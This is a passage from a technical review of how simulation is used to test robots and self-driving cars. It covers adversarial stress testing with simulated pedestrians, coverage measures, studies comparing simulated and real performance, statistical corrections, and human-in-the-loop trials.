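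A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the pedestrian. At each time step it picks the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed, since bad sensor data can also cause a collision. The simulator then advances one step and reports whether the car has hit the pedestrian. Each step carries a penalty of ln(1 + M), where M is the distance, in standard deviations, between the chosen action and the pedestrian model's average action, which is to keep walking as before. A collision ends the run with no further penalty. A run without a collision loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each unit of distance left between the car and the pedestrian, which steers early attempts towards the car. After each batch of runs, the algorithm makes actions with smaller penalties more likely, and it ends up with the lowest-penalty collision it could find.

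The car in this study used a modified Intelligent Driver Model rather than a learned policy. It stopped for the nearest person in the road and ignored anyone still on the pavement. In one set-up, the pedestrian started 4 m from the middle of the lane and kept walking at 1.4 m/s, and the car reacted too late. The obvious repair is to make the car track people on the pavement. In the other two set-ups, a pedestrian at the road's edge stepped out and then turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for those collisions and concede that the collisions offer no guidance for improving the car.

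The study also compared reinforcement learning with a tree search that explores branching sequences of events. In the two set-ups where the pedestrian had to turn, reinforcement learning needed less than 0.2% of the simulator steps that the tree search needed. In the easy set-up it needed 43%, so Koren and colleagues' claim that it always needed under 1% doesn't match their own figures.

Their method required a new search for every starting position and access to the simulator's internal state. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) aimed to remove both restrictions in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. This suits learned policies, since a tester can run a neural network without understanding its internals. However, the search assumes that its choices determine everything that happens, and a learned policy like the doorway robot's picks its actions partly at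 random. The tester therefore has to fix the policy's random numbers or let the search choose them too, with a penalty for unlikely ones.

At the doorway, the search would control the person's acceleration and the noise in the lidar. Its results would depend on the definition of failure. If only active collisions counted, it would look for cases where a person appears at the last moment. If the robot's failure to arrive also counted, it might soon produce a simulated person who blocks the door on purpose, like the people who defeated a robot in the corridor trial described earlier.

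### The attacker who dives under the wheels

An adversarial simulated human is one that a tester has optimised to make the policy fail. The easiest way to make almost any vehicle fail is to have the simulated human do something absurd. When Feng and colleagues rewarded their network only for crashes, it produced one in which three cars worked together to box in the test vehicle, which drivers rarely do on a motorway. Similarly, if a simulated pedestrian dives under the wheels of a moving car, the crash doesn't reveal a flaw in the policy, because no car can stop instantly.

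Stress testing has a milder form of the same problem, even though it penalises unlikely actions. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that it tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same kinds. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and got a larger and more varied set of failures.

Testers have several ways to weed out absurd cases. A limit on likelihood is the easiest to apply, because software can check it on every run. But it is only as good as the model that supplies the probabilities, and a convenient substitute for probability can go badly wrong. Under the penalty ln(1 + M), ten steps that are each one standard deviation from normal have a total penalty of 6.9, while a single step of ten standard deviations has a penalty of 2.4. The search therefore favors the single violent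 step, even though the ten mild steps are about 10¹⁹ times as probable under the bell curve that Koren and colleagues use as their pedestrian model. Even with correct arithmetic, a model in which people usually keep walking gives a low probability to a child who turns back for a dropped toy, and may rank that case with the absurd ones.

Taking rare behaviour from recordings avoids some of this. Chen and colleagues, whose method for steering traffic agents was described earlier, use SMART to find recorded drivers whose movements it assigns a low probability, and transfer their driving style to simulated drivers in similar surroundings. A real driver has behaved this way at least once, unless the low probability comes from a tracking error in the recording.

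An avoidability test asks whether a better driver could have prevented the collision. The result depends on when the better driver takes over. If a car 1.8 m wide is travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, a pedestrian who walks off the kerb at 1.4 m/s is in its path after 0.64 s, and the car travels 7 m in that time. Stopping takes 9 m under hard braking at 7 m/s², so a car 7 m away when the pedestrian leaves the kerb cannot stop in time. But in the one useful collision that Koren and colleagues found, the pedestrian began walking 3.1 m from the car's path and was in plain view for 2.2 s, during which the car covered 25 m. A test in which the better driver took over only when the pedestrian left the kerb would have discarded that collision as unavoidable.

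Koren and colleagues would prefer to search only for collisions that are the car's fault, which requires a formal definition of blame. (Tests against a model of a careful human driver, discussed later with deployment, provide one such standard.) Lee's alternative, differential stress testing, looks for events in which one system fails and another does not. The second system's success shows that the failure was avoidable. The method can't find mistakes that both systems make, so it works best when they have little in common. Two versions of one policy may fail in mostly the same situations.

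People can also watch the failures and discard the implausible ones. They notice problems that no rule covers, such as a pedestrian who never looks at the car. But reviewing 10,000 failures at a minute each takes 167 hours, and reviewers who have just seen a collision may overestimate how easy it was to foresee. They also have little idea how often a strange but possible act occurs. I expect the checks to work best in order of increasing effort, with a loose likelihood limit first, then an avoidability test, then human review of what remains.

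### Scenarios that nobody recorded

Instead of searching for scenarios, a tester can produce them with a generative model. Language models can write them, as in GROVE, which turns a sentence about a hospital into a simulated crowd. The scenarios are varied, and a prompt for trouble at a hospital door will produce wheelchairs, spilled coffee and a visitor walking backwards with a phone. Many of the results have to be discarded, though, as they were in HRIBench.

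A world model generates what the robot's sensors would pick up next, given what the robot does. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo's model produces camera and lidar images, and a simulation can begin with a real event and continue with generated ones. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. A company spokeswoman, quoted by the transport news site TTNews, said that conventional simulation is limited by the data collected on the road, while the new model can simulate situations the fleet has never observed.

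Such a model can show whether the car's software copes with the sight of an elephant, but the elephant may not behave like a real one. A generated child who runs after a ball may not behave realistically either. The model learned from a huge collection of videos, but few of them can show people reacting to a driverless car at close range. Testers also need to check whether a fault in the simulation caused a failure. For example, the car may hit a generated pedestrian because the pedestrian vanished for a few frames, which can't happen on a real street.

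Neither kind of generator supplies the probability that each situation would occur naturally, which importance sampling needs. The share of generated situations in which a robot fails is therefore not an estimate of how often it would fail in a real hospital.

### Counting what the tests covered

Since no tester can run everything, developers also report coverage, the share of a list of possibilities that they tested. The list can be a parameter grid, with a few values for each quantity that describes a scenario. Ten values for each of six quantities, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, make a million combinations, so 200,000 tests give 20% coverage. A common combination counts as much toward coverage as an almost impossible one. Tests can also miss failures that occur between grid values. A car 4.5 m long at 25 mph passes a given spot in 0.4 s, so a grid that varies the pedestrian's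 arrival in half-second steps can skip the arrival times that lead to a collision.

A coarser method is to count scenario categories. A tester lists types of encounter, such as meeting at a doorway or overtaking in a corridor, and counts how many the tests included. Twenty types are easy to cover one at a time, but accidents often involve more than one thing going wrong, and twenty types form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

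A third list contains the operating conditions the developer designed the robot for, such as weather, lighting and road type. Feng and colleagues mention a scheme with six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes and events, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. Their own test focuses on moving objects and road geometry, so its thousandfold speed-up is not evidence about driving in rain.

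These measures cover only situations that someone has listed in advance. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts how, in October 2023, a driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian along. A test grid that varies only pedestrians' speeds and starting positions would not include a person who is already under the car.

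The Good–Turing estimate approximates the share of future encounters that will be of a type not yet recorded. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a robot has recorded 10,000 encounters and 12 types occurred only once, about 0.12% of future encounters should be of a new type. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it does not predict what the new types will be or how dangerous they will be.

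Everyone lists children among the dangerous cases, but that doesn't help much if the data contain few of them. In a November 2023 report on internal safety assessments at Cruise, the news site The Intercept said that the company's driverless cars had met too few small children to give it much basis for estimating the risk. According to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, the company knew that its cars had problems detecting children and kept the cars on the road. Detection was not the only problem, because in one test drive the software recognised a child-sized dummy and the car still hit it at 28 mph. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority and that no vehicle, with or without a human driver, has zero risk of a collision.

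An excellent overall record can hide such a gap. Suppose a fleet passes a million pedestrians without hitting one, and one in a thousand is a small child. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the collision rate is three in a million for pedestrians in general but three in a thousand for children. The fleet would have to pass a billion pedestrians without hitting a child to bring the limit for children down to three in a million. The developer could simulate the children instead, but the model of how they move would be based on the same thousand encounters.

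## How well simulated scores predict real robot performance

The most direct evidence on whether simulated scores predict real ones comes from studies that run policies in a real room and in a simulated copy of it, then compare the scores. The robots in these studies mostly drive around furniture or move objects on a table. No people are present, so the comparisons test a simulator's physics and sensing but not its human model.

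### Sliding along the walls

Kadian and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room, built a copy of it in the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation policies in both. With the simulator settings from a public 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, so a policy's simulated score was almost no help in predicting how well it would do on a real robot.

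Kadian and colleagues traced most of the problem to collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it, so a 25 cm step at 30 degrees to the wall would move it about 22 cm along the wall. The policies had learned to use this sliding to get past obstacles, but a real robot that hits a wall tends to stop. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, including turning sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.844. Because they tuned the settings against real results, the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for a new set of policies.

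In the more recent *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested one navigation policy in several connected rooms and in a simulated reconstruction of them. The robot found its target in 12 of 20 simulated runs and 10 of 20 real ones. With so few runs, the true success rate in simulation could be anywhere from 20 percentage points below the real one to 40 points above it.

### Three measures of agreement

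Write Rᵢ for the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ for its simulated success rate, and N for the number of policies. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}.$$

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. The mean maximum rank violation measures how serious the ranking mistakes are:

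$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

For each policy, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) finds the largest difference in real-world performance between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. It then averages these differences over all policies.

Suppose policies A, B and C have real success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and simulated rates of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5. The simulator ranks B and C in the wrong order. Their real rates differ by 0.1, so B and C each have a violation of 0.1, A has none, and the mean violation is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. The Pearson correlation is 0.79. The rank correlation is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if B's real rate were 29 points higher than C's instead of 10. The mean violation would be much larger in that case, so it is a better guide to how much real success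 rate is lost by choosing the wrong policy.

None of the three measures detects a constant error. If the simulated rates were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each would be 30 percentage points too low, but both correlations would be 1 and the violation would be 0. A developer could still use this simulator to pick the best policy, but a hospital couldn't directly use its scores to decide whether a robot fails rarely enough to work there. A study should therefore also report the average difference between simulated and real scores.

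### Recent results with robot arms

Since late 2025, several groups have made such comparisons for robot arms. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a video of two to five minutes into a simulated scene. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as small coloured discs that a computer can redraw from any angle, and extracts solid surfaces from them for the physics. A new test scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) also simulates ropes and plush toys. It models each as masses joined by springs, and fits the springs to a video of someone handling the object.

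*WorldComposer* builds its scenes from panoramic photographs. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, replace the physics engine with a neural network that generates video. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators, called VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM. (VLA stands for vision-language-action model, the type of policy it tests.)

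| Study | Policies | Tasks | Real runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 4 | 6 | 20 per policy and task | r = 0.90 on average, 0.81 at worst |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4, at several stages of training | 3 | 16 to 27 per version and task | r = 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Lu and colleagues | 4 | 3, at four levels of novelty | 960 in total | r = 0.91 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4, at several stages of training | 4 | 20 per version and task | Strong positive correlation |
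| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | 9 | 1,115 in total | ρ = 0.40 to 0.70, depending on the simulator |

A high correlation across four policies is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation would be 0.9 or more one time in 20. PolaRiS's six tasks add some evidence, but the same policies appear in all of them, so a simulator that only got their overall order right would produce fairly high correlations on every task. Jain and colleagues also compared their simulated scores with those from RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots, and found a correlation of 0.98. They stress that their simulated tasks cover only a small part of what RoboArena tests and leave out soft objects and complicated contact.

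The results still predict real performance much better than those from LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark that does not copy real scenes. Nearly all the policies succeeded 90% to 95% of the time in LIBERO, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Jain and colleagues tested the effects of simulated images and simulated physics separately. The policy performed no worse when it received real images and the simulator computed the arm's movements. Its performance fell by about 25% over three tasks when it received simulated images while controlling the real arm. They tested only one policy, on tasks with rigid objects.

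Zhang and colleagues found that visual and physical errors both matter, and that their importance depends on the task. They scanned their scenes with a phone, which records colours differently from the robot's cameras. Without colour correction, the correlation fell from 0.915 to 0.529 when the task was pushing a T-shaped block. Physics mattered more when the task was packing a plush toy into a box. Giving all the simulated toy's springs the same stiffness lowered the correlation from 0.944 to 0.694.

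They also found a case in which a low rank violation was misleading. On a rope task, a standard simulator had a correlation of only 0.24, but its rank violation was smaller than that of a version of their own simulator with a correlation of 0.71. The policies nearly always failed in the standard simulator, and a simulator that barely distinguishes between policies has fewer chances to put them in the wrong order. In the three-policy example, a simulator in which every policy fails would have a violation of 0.167, compared with 0.267 for one that completely reverses the order.

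To make the policies less sensitive to small visual differences, Jain and colleagues gave each one a short round of extra training that included about 350 simulated demonstrations, all from scenes and tasks that were not in the test. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably. *A Practical Recipe* tried a similar step with REALM, using demonstrations of the test tasks themselves, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875. In both studies, too much extra training made the agreement worse. Even the right amount means that the simulated score belongs to a slightly different network if the developer then deploys the original policy.

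The improvement with REALM is less certain than it appears from the two figures. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five policies lowers ρ by 0.1, so the gain is equivalent to fewer than two such swaps in each of the four rankings that were averaged. The real rankings are also uncertain, because each policy had at most 45 real runs for each type of change to the scene or instruction. With 45 runs each, two policies with true success rates of 50% and 60% would be ranked in the wrong order about one time in six.

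*A Practical Recipe* also checked whether the simulators reproduce the policies' weaknesses. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new layouts, while changes in lighting or instruction wording mattered less. REALM reproduced this pattern fairly well. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance most, which could lead a developer to spend months collecting training data with varied layouts instead of varied objects.

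### Errors behind a correlation of 0.91

The detailed results in *WorldComposer* show large errors despite a high correlation between simulated and real success rates (r = 0.91). That correlation is based on 16 data points, each averaging a policy's success over three tasks, so some of the errors cancel. The simulated success rate was about 19 percentage points too high for folding cloth and 13 too low for opening a microwave. Across all 48 combinations of policy, task and level of novelty, the correlation is about 0.80 and the average error is 17 percentage points. In the worst case, a policy that had to set a table with unfamiliar objects succeeded in 53% of simulated runs and 90% of real ones. Each real success rate comes from 20 runs, so its standard error is up to 11 percentage points. This accounts for some of the differences but is unlikely to account for one of 37 percentage points.

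Testing at different levels of novelty also raises the correlation. Unfamiliar scenes and objects lower success both in simulation and in reality, so the two sets of scores would correlate somewhat even if the simulated scores did not reflect differences between policies.

Lu and colleagues also tested one set of networks in simulation and another on the real robot, training the first on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and the second on 50 real ones. Their result therefore suggests that the same training methods do well in both settings. It doesn't show that a particular network will score about the same on the real robot as in simulation, which developers usually need to know before a trial.

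### Generated video in place of physics

A learned video simulator is a world model, like Waymo's for driving. A neural network predicts the next camera image from the most recent ones and the robot's commands, and the policy responds to that image with its next command. Nobody has to model friction or a rope's stiffness by hand, because the network learns their effects from recordings. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each task on about 600 short recordings of a two-armed robot handling the objects. One person collected the recordings in about six hours.

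Errors can build up, as they do with learned traffic agents, so Wang and colleagues add noise to the past images during training. The model can run for more than ten minutes without the picture breaking down.

On three of the four tasks, policies scored slightly higher in the generated video than in reality. This matters little for choosing between policies, but if success meant avoiding harm, it would make a policy look safer than it is. The 20 starting positions for each task resembled those in the model's training data, so the comparison provides little evidence about unfamiliar arrangements.

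Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) studied unfamiliar arrangements in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The team adapted Veo, a general video generator, to follow a robot's commands, and edited the starting images to add new objects and backgrounds. They checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks. The model correctly predicted which versions would do better and which kinds of change would hurt performance most. The team also used it to search for unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk. However, accurate rankings on tabletop tasks are not evidence that a generated person would react to the robot like a real one.

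Other video models do much worse. Jain and colleagues found that Ctrl-World, a publicly available one, often hallucinated when the robot touched an object. Its mean maximum rank violation was 0.22, so a developer who relied on its scores could easily pick a policy more than 20 points worse than another.

### When developers optimise the simulated score

Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Contact-Anchored Policies* that even minor mismatches between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its simulated score. They cite a 2025 study of robot manipulation by Barreiros and colleagues.

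The warning is compatible with the high correlations, because those come from policies that differ a great deal. Suppose the real success rates of a group of policies have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the simulator adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation is then

$$r=\frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2+10^2}}\approx 0.89.$$

Suppose a developer uses the same simulator to compare successive versions of one policy, and the versions' real success rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points. The correlation falls to 3/√(3² + 10²), or 0.29. If one version is really 3 points better than another, it will score higher in the simulator only 58% of the time.

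This calculation may be too pessimistic, since similar versions probably share much of the simulator's error, and shared errors cancel in a comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that simulated scores tracked changes in real success during training fairly well. In one case, both simulated and real success peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped sharply by 7,000. But a change that large is easier to detect than the small gains developers often pursue.

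Simulated scores are a greater concern for policies trained inside the simulator. The policies tested by Zhang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues learned from real demonstrations, so they could not have learned to exploit the simulator's faults. The policies in PolaRiS had only a little simulated training. But many of the navigation and driving policies described in earlier sections learned by trial and error in simulation, as did the wall-sliding robots. I would not expect a correlation of 0.9 from the robot-arm studies to hold for these policies.

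Cui and colleagues try to make their simulated score hard to exploit by generating a new scene for every run, with random textures and objects drawn from a pool of 915. To check the score, they sent four versions of a grasping policy to an evaluator who did not know the simulated results. The simulator predicted the real results well, even though its images are not realistic. The final version succeeded in 80% of simulated runs and in 70% to 83% of runs on four real robots. However, four versions that each improve on the last are an easy test.

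They also used the simulator to look for causes of failure. One version often closed its gripper on an object but barely lifted it. This led them to find many moments in the training data when the gripper hardly moved after a grasp. They removed these, and the next version did better in simulation and on the real robot. A developer can use a simulator this way even when its scores are off by ten points, because they can check the explanation in the training data and on the real robot.

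### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A developer who can run some real trials can use them to measure the simulator's error and subtract it from the simulated score. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela et al., 2025) applies it to robots under the name SureSim.

The tester draws n scenarios at random and runs each both in simulation and on the real robot, which gives pairs of scores S and Y. The tester also runs N further scenarios in simulation only. The estimate of the real average is the simulated average plus the average paired difference:

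$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j-S_j\right).$$

Suppose a policy averages 0.80 over 1,000 simulated runs, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. In 40 paired trials, the real score averages 0.12 lower than the simulated one. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

If the two sets of scenarios are independent, the variance of this estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_S^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{Y-S}^2}{n},\qquad \sigma_{Y-S}^2=\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_S^2-2c\,\sigma_Y\sigma_S,$$

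where each σ is a standard deviation and c is the correlation between real and simulated scores from one run to the next. Suppose σ is 0.40 for simulated scores, 0.45 for real ones and 0.30 for the differences, which corresponds to c = 0.76. The standard error is then 0.049, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.78. The 40 real trials alone would have a standard error of 0.071, and it would take 84 of them to match the combined estimate. The simulated runs alone would give a much narrower interval, from about 0.78 to 0.82, around what is probably the wrong value.

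The method works less well when the simulator can't predict which runs will fail. If c were 0.3, the standard error would be 0.081, and the tester would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator. The tester can avoid this loss of precision by multiplying the simulated scores by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. With the best weight and a very large N, the method saves a fraction c² of the real trials.

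Badithela and colleagues report savings of 20% to 25% in tests with two kinds of policy. Under this formula, that implies a c of only about 0.45 to 0.5, but the comparison is rough because their confidence intervals use a more cautious method. Savings can be modest even when the correlations in the table are high, because those correlations compare policies with one another. A simulator can correctly show that one policy succeeds in 80% of runs and another in 50%, and still be wrong about which runs fail.

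The correction applies only to the policy and the range of scenarios in the paired trials. Retraining the policy may change the simulator's error, so the developer needs new real trials to measure it.

### What carries over when people are present

Paired trials are fairly easy to arrange with objects but harder with people. Zhang and colleagues overlaid the simulated starting position on the live camera picture so that an operator could put the rope or toy in the same place. A tester can put a person at the same doorway with the same instructions, but the person will not react the same way the second time because they have already met the robot.

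Prediction-powered inference needs only a simulated and a real score for the same scenario in each pair, not an exact repetition. The corrected average is therefore still right if the tester samples both scenarios and people at random. But people vary, and the simulator can't predict whether the next participant will be timid or in a hurry. This lowers c, so simulated runs save fewer real trials than they do in tests with objects.

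Repeated trials with the same person also give less information than the same number of trials with different people. Suppose eight people do five trials each, and the paired differences from any one person have a correlation of 0.3. The 40 trials then give only about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the standard error in the example rises from 0.049 to about 0.071. If people change as they get used to the robot, an average over five trials also differs from what a first-time visitor would experience.

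Collisions are the hardest outcome to correct for. If no collisions occur in 40 real trials or their simulated counterparts, every paired difference is zero, and the corrected collision rate equals the simulated rate. The real rate could still be as high as 7%, and testers can't safely measure it more precisely by letting a robot run into people.

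## What happens when real people replace the simulated ones

In a human-in-the-loop test, a real person controls the human figure inside the simulator with a keyboard, a steering wheel or a virtual-reality headset. This lets testers see how real people affect a policy's score without the risk of a physical robot hurting anyone. The scenarios, physics and scoring rules stay the same, so any change in the score comes from either the person or the controls.

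### Thirty people tidy a house

Puig and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they introduced Habitat 3.0. The robot and a partner have to put away two objects in an unfamiliar house. The robot receives depth camera images, each object's location and destination, and its partner's distance and direction. It gets no information about which object the partner will fetch.

A path planner gives each simulated partner a series of waypoints. At each one, the partner turns in place, then repeats one recorded walking cycle until it reaches the next. To pick something up, it blends stored reaching poses, and the object attaches to its hand. This crude movement probably has little effect on the score, which depends mostly on who fetches what.

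Puig and colleagues trained one robot with a single simulated partner that was learning at the same time. They trained another with three scripted partners: one always moved the first object, one always moved the second, and one moved both. They then tested each robot with ten partners, about a third of them familiar from training. Six had learned their behaviour and tended to concentrate on one object. The other four followed scripts in which one moved both objects, two moved one object each, and one stood still.

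The robot trained with one partner succeeded in 98.5% of runs with that partner but in only 51% with the ten test partners, because it had learned to fetch one particular object. The pair finished the task if the partner fetched the other object, but if both went for the same one, they usually left the other where it was. The success rate of the robot trained with several partners fell only from 78% to 72%.

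Then 30 people took the partner's role, using a mouse and keyboard. After a short practice, each did ten runs alone and ten with each robot, in an order chosen to balance out the effects of learning. Efficiency in the table compares the pair's speed with the partner's speed alone.

| Measure | Robot trained with one partner | Robot trained with three |
|---|---|---|
| Success with simulated partners | 51% | 72% |
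| Success with people | 100% | 100% |
| Efficiency with simulated partners | 106% | 102% |
| Efficiency with people | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects the robot moved, with people | 36% | 44% |
| Runs with a collision, with people | 12% | 13% |

Puig and colleagues conclude that the simulated test can indicate how robots will rank with real partners, because the order was the same in simulation and with people for both efficiency and the robot's share of the work. The evidence on efficiency is weak. The simulated figures differ by only four points, while their spreads are 34 and 15 points. With people, the difference in completion time just missed significance (p = 0.053), and a clear answer would probably have required about twice as many participants. With only two robots, the order would also match by chance half the time. The evidence on the share of work is better, since the two robots'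 95% confidence intervals with people do not overlap.

The largest simulated difference, 21 points in success rate, disappeared with real people. A developer who chose by simulated success rate would have picked the several-partner robot, but people were, if anything, slower with it. People noticed which object the robot was going for and fetched the other one, or stepped aside to let it pass. The scripted partners could not change their plans this way. In the Overcooked experiments, too, real people worked around a rigid policy's habits better than the simulated cook could.

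In simulation, robots trained with one partner collided with unfamiliar partners more often than those trained with several, but with people the two rates were almost the same, at about one run in eight. That would be alarming in a real house, but neither rate is a good estimate of what would happen there, because the participants were steering a figure with a keyboard and had nothing to fear from the robot.

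### Partners who keep moving while the robot computes

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) uses longer household tasks that each begin with a one-sentence request, such as to clear the toys away before arranging the plants. It uses the Habitat 3.0 simulator and its tool for human participants. A language model chooses the robot's next action, and in the automated tests another language model controls the simulated person.

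In a study with 129 participants, Chang and colleagues compared two robots. One used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and the other used the 8-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned on the larger model's successful runs. Both models date from 2024, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the differences between simulated and real partners are still instructive.

| Who did the task | Success | Simulation steps |
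|---|---|---|
| Simulated person and large-model robot | 73% | 3,295 |
| Simulated person and small-model robot | 70% | 3,229 |
| Real person and large-model robot | 91% | 4,268 |
| Real person and small-model robot | 92% | 3,443 |
| Real person alone | 93% | 3,047 |
| Two real people | 93% | 2,370 |

Success rose by about 20 percentage points when real people replaced the simulated partner, but people working alone did slightly better. Chang and colleagues had also removed tasks that people couldn't solve in six attempts, which partly explains the high human scores. The 91% and 92% success rates with the robot therefore mostly measure how well people can finish a task despite its mistakes, from which the simulated person could not recover.

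The simulation correctly predicted that the robot would slow its partner down. Two language models working together needed 31% more steps than one working alone, while people needed 40% more steps with the large-model robot than alone, and 13% more with the small-model robot. But the simulation did not predict the difference between the two robots. Their simulated step counts were within 2% of each other, whereas people finished in 19% fewer steps with the small model than with the large one. Chang and colleagues attribute this to speed, since the small model responds 8.6 times as fast. A real person keeps working while the robot's model computes, and may finish the next job before the model selects an action.

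This also helps explain how the work was divided. In simulation, the robot completed about 60% of the sub-tasks, but alongside real people it completed only 16% with the large model and 26% with the small one. When two people did the task together, the one playing the robot completed 59%. A tester who compared the simulated robot with that person would have found their shares nearly the same, even though the simulated robot's share was more than twice what either robot completed with a real partner.

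Driving tests with real people have the same timing problem. *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) presents a simulator in which a person drives one car with a steering wheel or keyboard and a planner drives another. The simulator updates both cars about every 10 milliseconds and typically requests a new plan every 100 milliseconds. If the planner takes longer, its car continues along the old plan while the person keeps driving. A slow planner's delay therefore hurts its driving, which would not happen if the simulation waited for each plan.

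The controls also affect how people drive. With the keyboard, the simulated brake pedal takes 0.4 seconds to press fully, and the steering stops at 65% of its full range. A late swerve may therefore reflect the keyboard more than the driver. Bi and Wang's software can save an encounter, such as a real person's aggressive cut-in, and reuse it as a test scenario, but only through log replay.

### Patients in virtual reality

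A headset lets the simulated human have a real person's size and posture, which a keyboard can't do. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) used one to test policies trained on the simulated patients of Assistive Gym. Eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 24 sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real hospital bed. The headset and two handheld controllers let them move the simulated patient's head, upper body and arms.

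The tasks were feeding, giving a drink, scratching an itch and washing an arm. Each task had one policy for the PR2, a large two-armed robot, and one for the Jaco, an arm mounted on the wheelchair. All eight policies had trained with a patient of average height who kept still. Each participant did one 20-second trial with each original policy and one with each revised version, described below.

| Task | PR2: simulated patient | PR2: real person | PR2: revised, real person | Jaco: simulated patient | Jaco: real person | Jaco: revised, real person |
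|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Washing | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 55% | 46% | 16% | 37% |

In simulation, the original policies did equally well on the two robots. With real people, the PR2's policies succeeded three times as often as the Jaco's. People probably helped the PR2 with feeding and drinking by leaning towards the spoon or cup. They couldn't help as easily when the robot went the wrong way, as when the PR2 moved away from people it was supposed to wash, or the Jaco moved behind the wheelchair instead of scratching an arm.

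Erickson and colleagues had already seen such failures in trials with members of their laboratory, and traced them to the simulated patient's torso, which had one fixed length for men, another for women, and a waist that did not vary. The policies take the positions of the patient's head or arm as inputs, so someone who was shorter or leaning to one side produced inputs that had not appeared in training.

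To fix the fault, Erickson and colleagues retrained all eight policies, drawing the torso length at random from a 20 cm range and tilting the waist by up to 10 degrees in each direction for each training run. With simulated patients, the revised policies scored about the same as the originals, so no one could have detected the fault or the repair from those scores. With real people, average success rose from 50% to 55% for the PR2 and from 16% to 37% for the Jaco.

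Participants also rated the revised policies higher for success, comfort and how safe they would feel with a real robot (p < 0.001 for all three). The washing policies still never wiped off the 30% of markers required for success, but their average rewards improved a good deal.

The experiment is too small to support the individual figures. With one pass-or-fail trial for each of eight people, rates can only be multiples of 12.5%, so the table's 45% must involve some other kind of averaging. The Jaco got worse at feeding. Participants had also practised each task with a revised policy, which may have made the revised versions easier to work with. The finding about torso length doesn't depend on these details, because trials with laboratory members had already revealed the problem.

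No participant had a tremor, weak arms or sore skin. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that their policies assume a cooperative patient.

### Handovers and pedestrians in the physical world

Tests with physical robots seldom compare simulated and real scores for several policies. The R2HandoverSim trials described earlier did so for four methods of handing over an object. Choosing the method with the fewest simulated touches would have meant choosing the one people rated least safe. The arm-washing and scratching trials with five people tested only one policy per task, so they showed that the policies could work, but not whether the simulator could identify a better one.

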